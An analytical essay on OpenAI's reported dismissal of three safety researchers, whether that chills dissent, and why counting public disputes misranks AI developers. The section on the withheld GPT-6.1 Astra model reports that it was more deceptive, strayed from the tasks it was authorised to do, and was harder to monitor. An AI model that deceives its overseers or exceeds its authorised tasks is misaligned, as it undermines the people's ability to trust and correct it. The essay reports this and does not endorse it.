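Korbak and his co-authors claimed that their dismissal was chilling the people who remained. That could be true whatever OpenAI's motive was, because onlookers react to what they believe happened. "If conduct that was considered normal last month now constitutes grounds for sudden dismissal," they wrote, everyone was left guessing what was allowed. A careful employee who doesn't know what is allowed will avoid anything that might not be, and may stop sending outside researchers even information that OpenAI wants them to have.

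There is little direct evidence that this happened. The three no longer worked at OpenAI when they described the mood there. They knew many people at the company, but colleagues who write to someone just dismissed are probably more upset than the rest. OpenAI has not published a staff survey or a count of internal concerns from before and after 1 October. The letter and Wang's post could themselves have added to the fear by telling thousands of employees that they might be next.

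A fall in public criticism would not prove the claim either. Staff were posting about extinction in September, in the weeks after a major breach and a prominent resignation, and some of that posting would have faded anyway. It would be stronger evidence if safety researchers kept posting about AI in general but stopped contacting METR, because they believe OpenAI punished contact with METR.

OpenAI could reduce any chilling effect on dissent, without revealing the evidence against the three, by doing as they asked and setting out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. An engineer would learn more about her own risk from a page of examples, such as which documents need approval and whether staff may use disappearing messages, than from a general assurance that OpenAI welcomes concerns.

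### The model OpenAI held back

Days before the dismissals became public, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a decision that seems to point the other way. Reuters reported this on 28 September. Jain said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

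Cancelling a flagship release costs money and disappoints customers, so it is better evidence of OpenAI's commitment to safety than a statement of values. If the company then dismissed three safety researchers within a few days for being too frank, the two events together might suggest a strong safety ethos and a low tolerance of dissent.

The first half of that conclusion is plausible but uncertain. A model that ignores instructions is also a bad product, so safety and commercial interests may have favoured the same decision. OpenAI had a cheaper new model, GPT-6.1 Sol, ready to launch on 29 September. Politicians were watching closely after the summer's breaches, and news of a federal investigation into OpenAI's safety practices broke that same week. Even a company with a fragile ethos might well be cautious when the pressures on it favour caution. A better test of OpenAI's ethos would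 be finding a similar fault in a model that customers want, when a competitor has just launched its own and Congress is not paying attention.

Whether OpenAI tolerated dissent depends on why it dismissed the three, which nobody outside the company can establish. The facts are therefore too thin to show that OpenAI had a safety ethos without tolerance of dissent, though they do show that this is possible. A company can cancel a release and still mistreat the people who test its models, so OpenAI's decision on Astra is no defence to the charge of retaliation.

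The timing also does not neatly fit the fragile-ethos hypothesis, which predicts that critics fare worst soon after leaders have compromised on safety. Here the dismissals followed a decision to be careful. A compromise may have come earlier, if OpenAI accepted a design that made Astra harder to monitor in exchange for better performance. Korbak had worked on why models of this class had become less monitorable, so he could have exposed it. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already said publicly that this kind of monitorability was fragile and getting worse, so it would be odd to dismiss a researcher for revealing the same trend.

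### Why so many dismissed critics

OpenAI has had similar disputes before. In 2024 it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on the Superalignment team, for allegedly leaking information. He said he had written a memo warning of poor security and had refused to sign the staff letter demanding that the board resign after it removed Altman. In *OpenAI #8*, the blogger thezvi thought this looked bad if true and complete, but stressed that it was only one side. In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed plans for erotic content in ChatGPT. According to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*, OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, and she called the allegation "absolutely false".

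In each case a critic lost their job, the company gave a reason unrelated to the criticism, and the critic disputed it. The pattern is suspicious, and anyone at OpenAI who is thinking of objecting will have noticed it. But it is weaker evidence of retaliation than it seems, because OpenAI employs so many critics. If it dismissed 1% of its staff each year for misconduct, regardless of their opinions, about four of the 394 people who signed "Pacing the Frontier" would lose their jobs each year, and each could truthfully say that this happened after they criticised the industry.

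Newspapers would probably report those four and ignore dismissed employees who had never spoken about safety. To detect retaliation, an investigator would have to compare critics with similar colleagues who kept quiet. The same is true for people who report problems through a formal channel.

A dismissal for cause can still be retaliation. A manager can ignore minor breaches by people she likes and enforce every rule against an employee whose criticism annoys her. The company's statement that the employee broke a rule would then be accurate, but the employee would still be right to say they lost their job because of the criticism.

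### Companies without public disputes

There is much less public evidence about other frontier developers. Two of the thirteen people behind the "Right to Warn" letter came from Google DeepMind. Gladstone AI interviewed staff at Google DeepMind and Meta, but did not say which complaints came from which company. xAI's best-known failing is releasing Grok 4 without the safety document it had promised, which is evidence about its ethos but not about how it treats employees who object.

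Having the fewest scandals doesn't show that a company is the safest place to dissent. The table uses three imaginary companies to show why.

| | Objections in a year | Share of objectors penalised | People penalised | Chance that each one goes public | Expected public disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 500 | 2% | 10 | 40% | 4 |
| Company B | 50 | 20% | 10 | 2% | 0.2 |
| Company C | 50 | 0% | 0 | – | 0 |

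An objector is ten times as likely to suffer for it at Company B as at Company A. Yet Company A will almost certainly have a public dispute during the year, while Company B has only an 18% chance of one. If an outsider initially thought a company was equally likely to resemble B or C, a year without public disputes would lower their estimate for B only from 50% to 45%.

Real companies differ in all of these respects. A researcher with savings, a large following and three job offers can publish a letter that would be too risky for a junior contractor. Reporters have more contacts at some developers than at others, and disputes at OpenAI get more prominent coverage. People who worry about catastrophic risk may also avoid a company they consider careless. That company would then have few objections to suppress and a comfortable, united staff, and it could go years without dismissing a critic.

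Openness adds to the imbalance because it makes disputes easier to see. OpenAI allowed its staff to criticise it on social media, so readers could see that Korbak's dismissal came weeks after his remarks in September. At a company that forbade such posts, the same dismissal would have looked like an ordinary departure. Ranking developers by how few public disputes they have would therefore favour those that prevent staff from airing them.

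Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI could give outsiders better evidence by each publishing how many safety objections it received last year, how many changed a decision, how many got a written reason and how many of the objectors still work there. If a company with no public disputes published these figures and let an auditor check them with former staff, it would have a real claim to rank above OpenAI.
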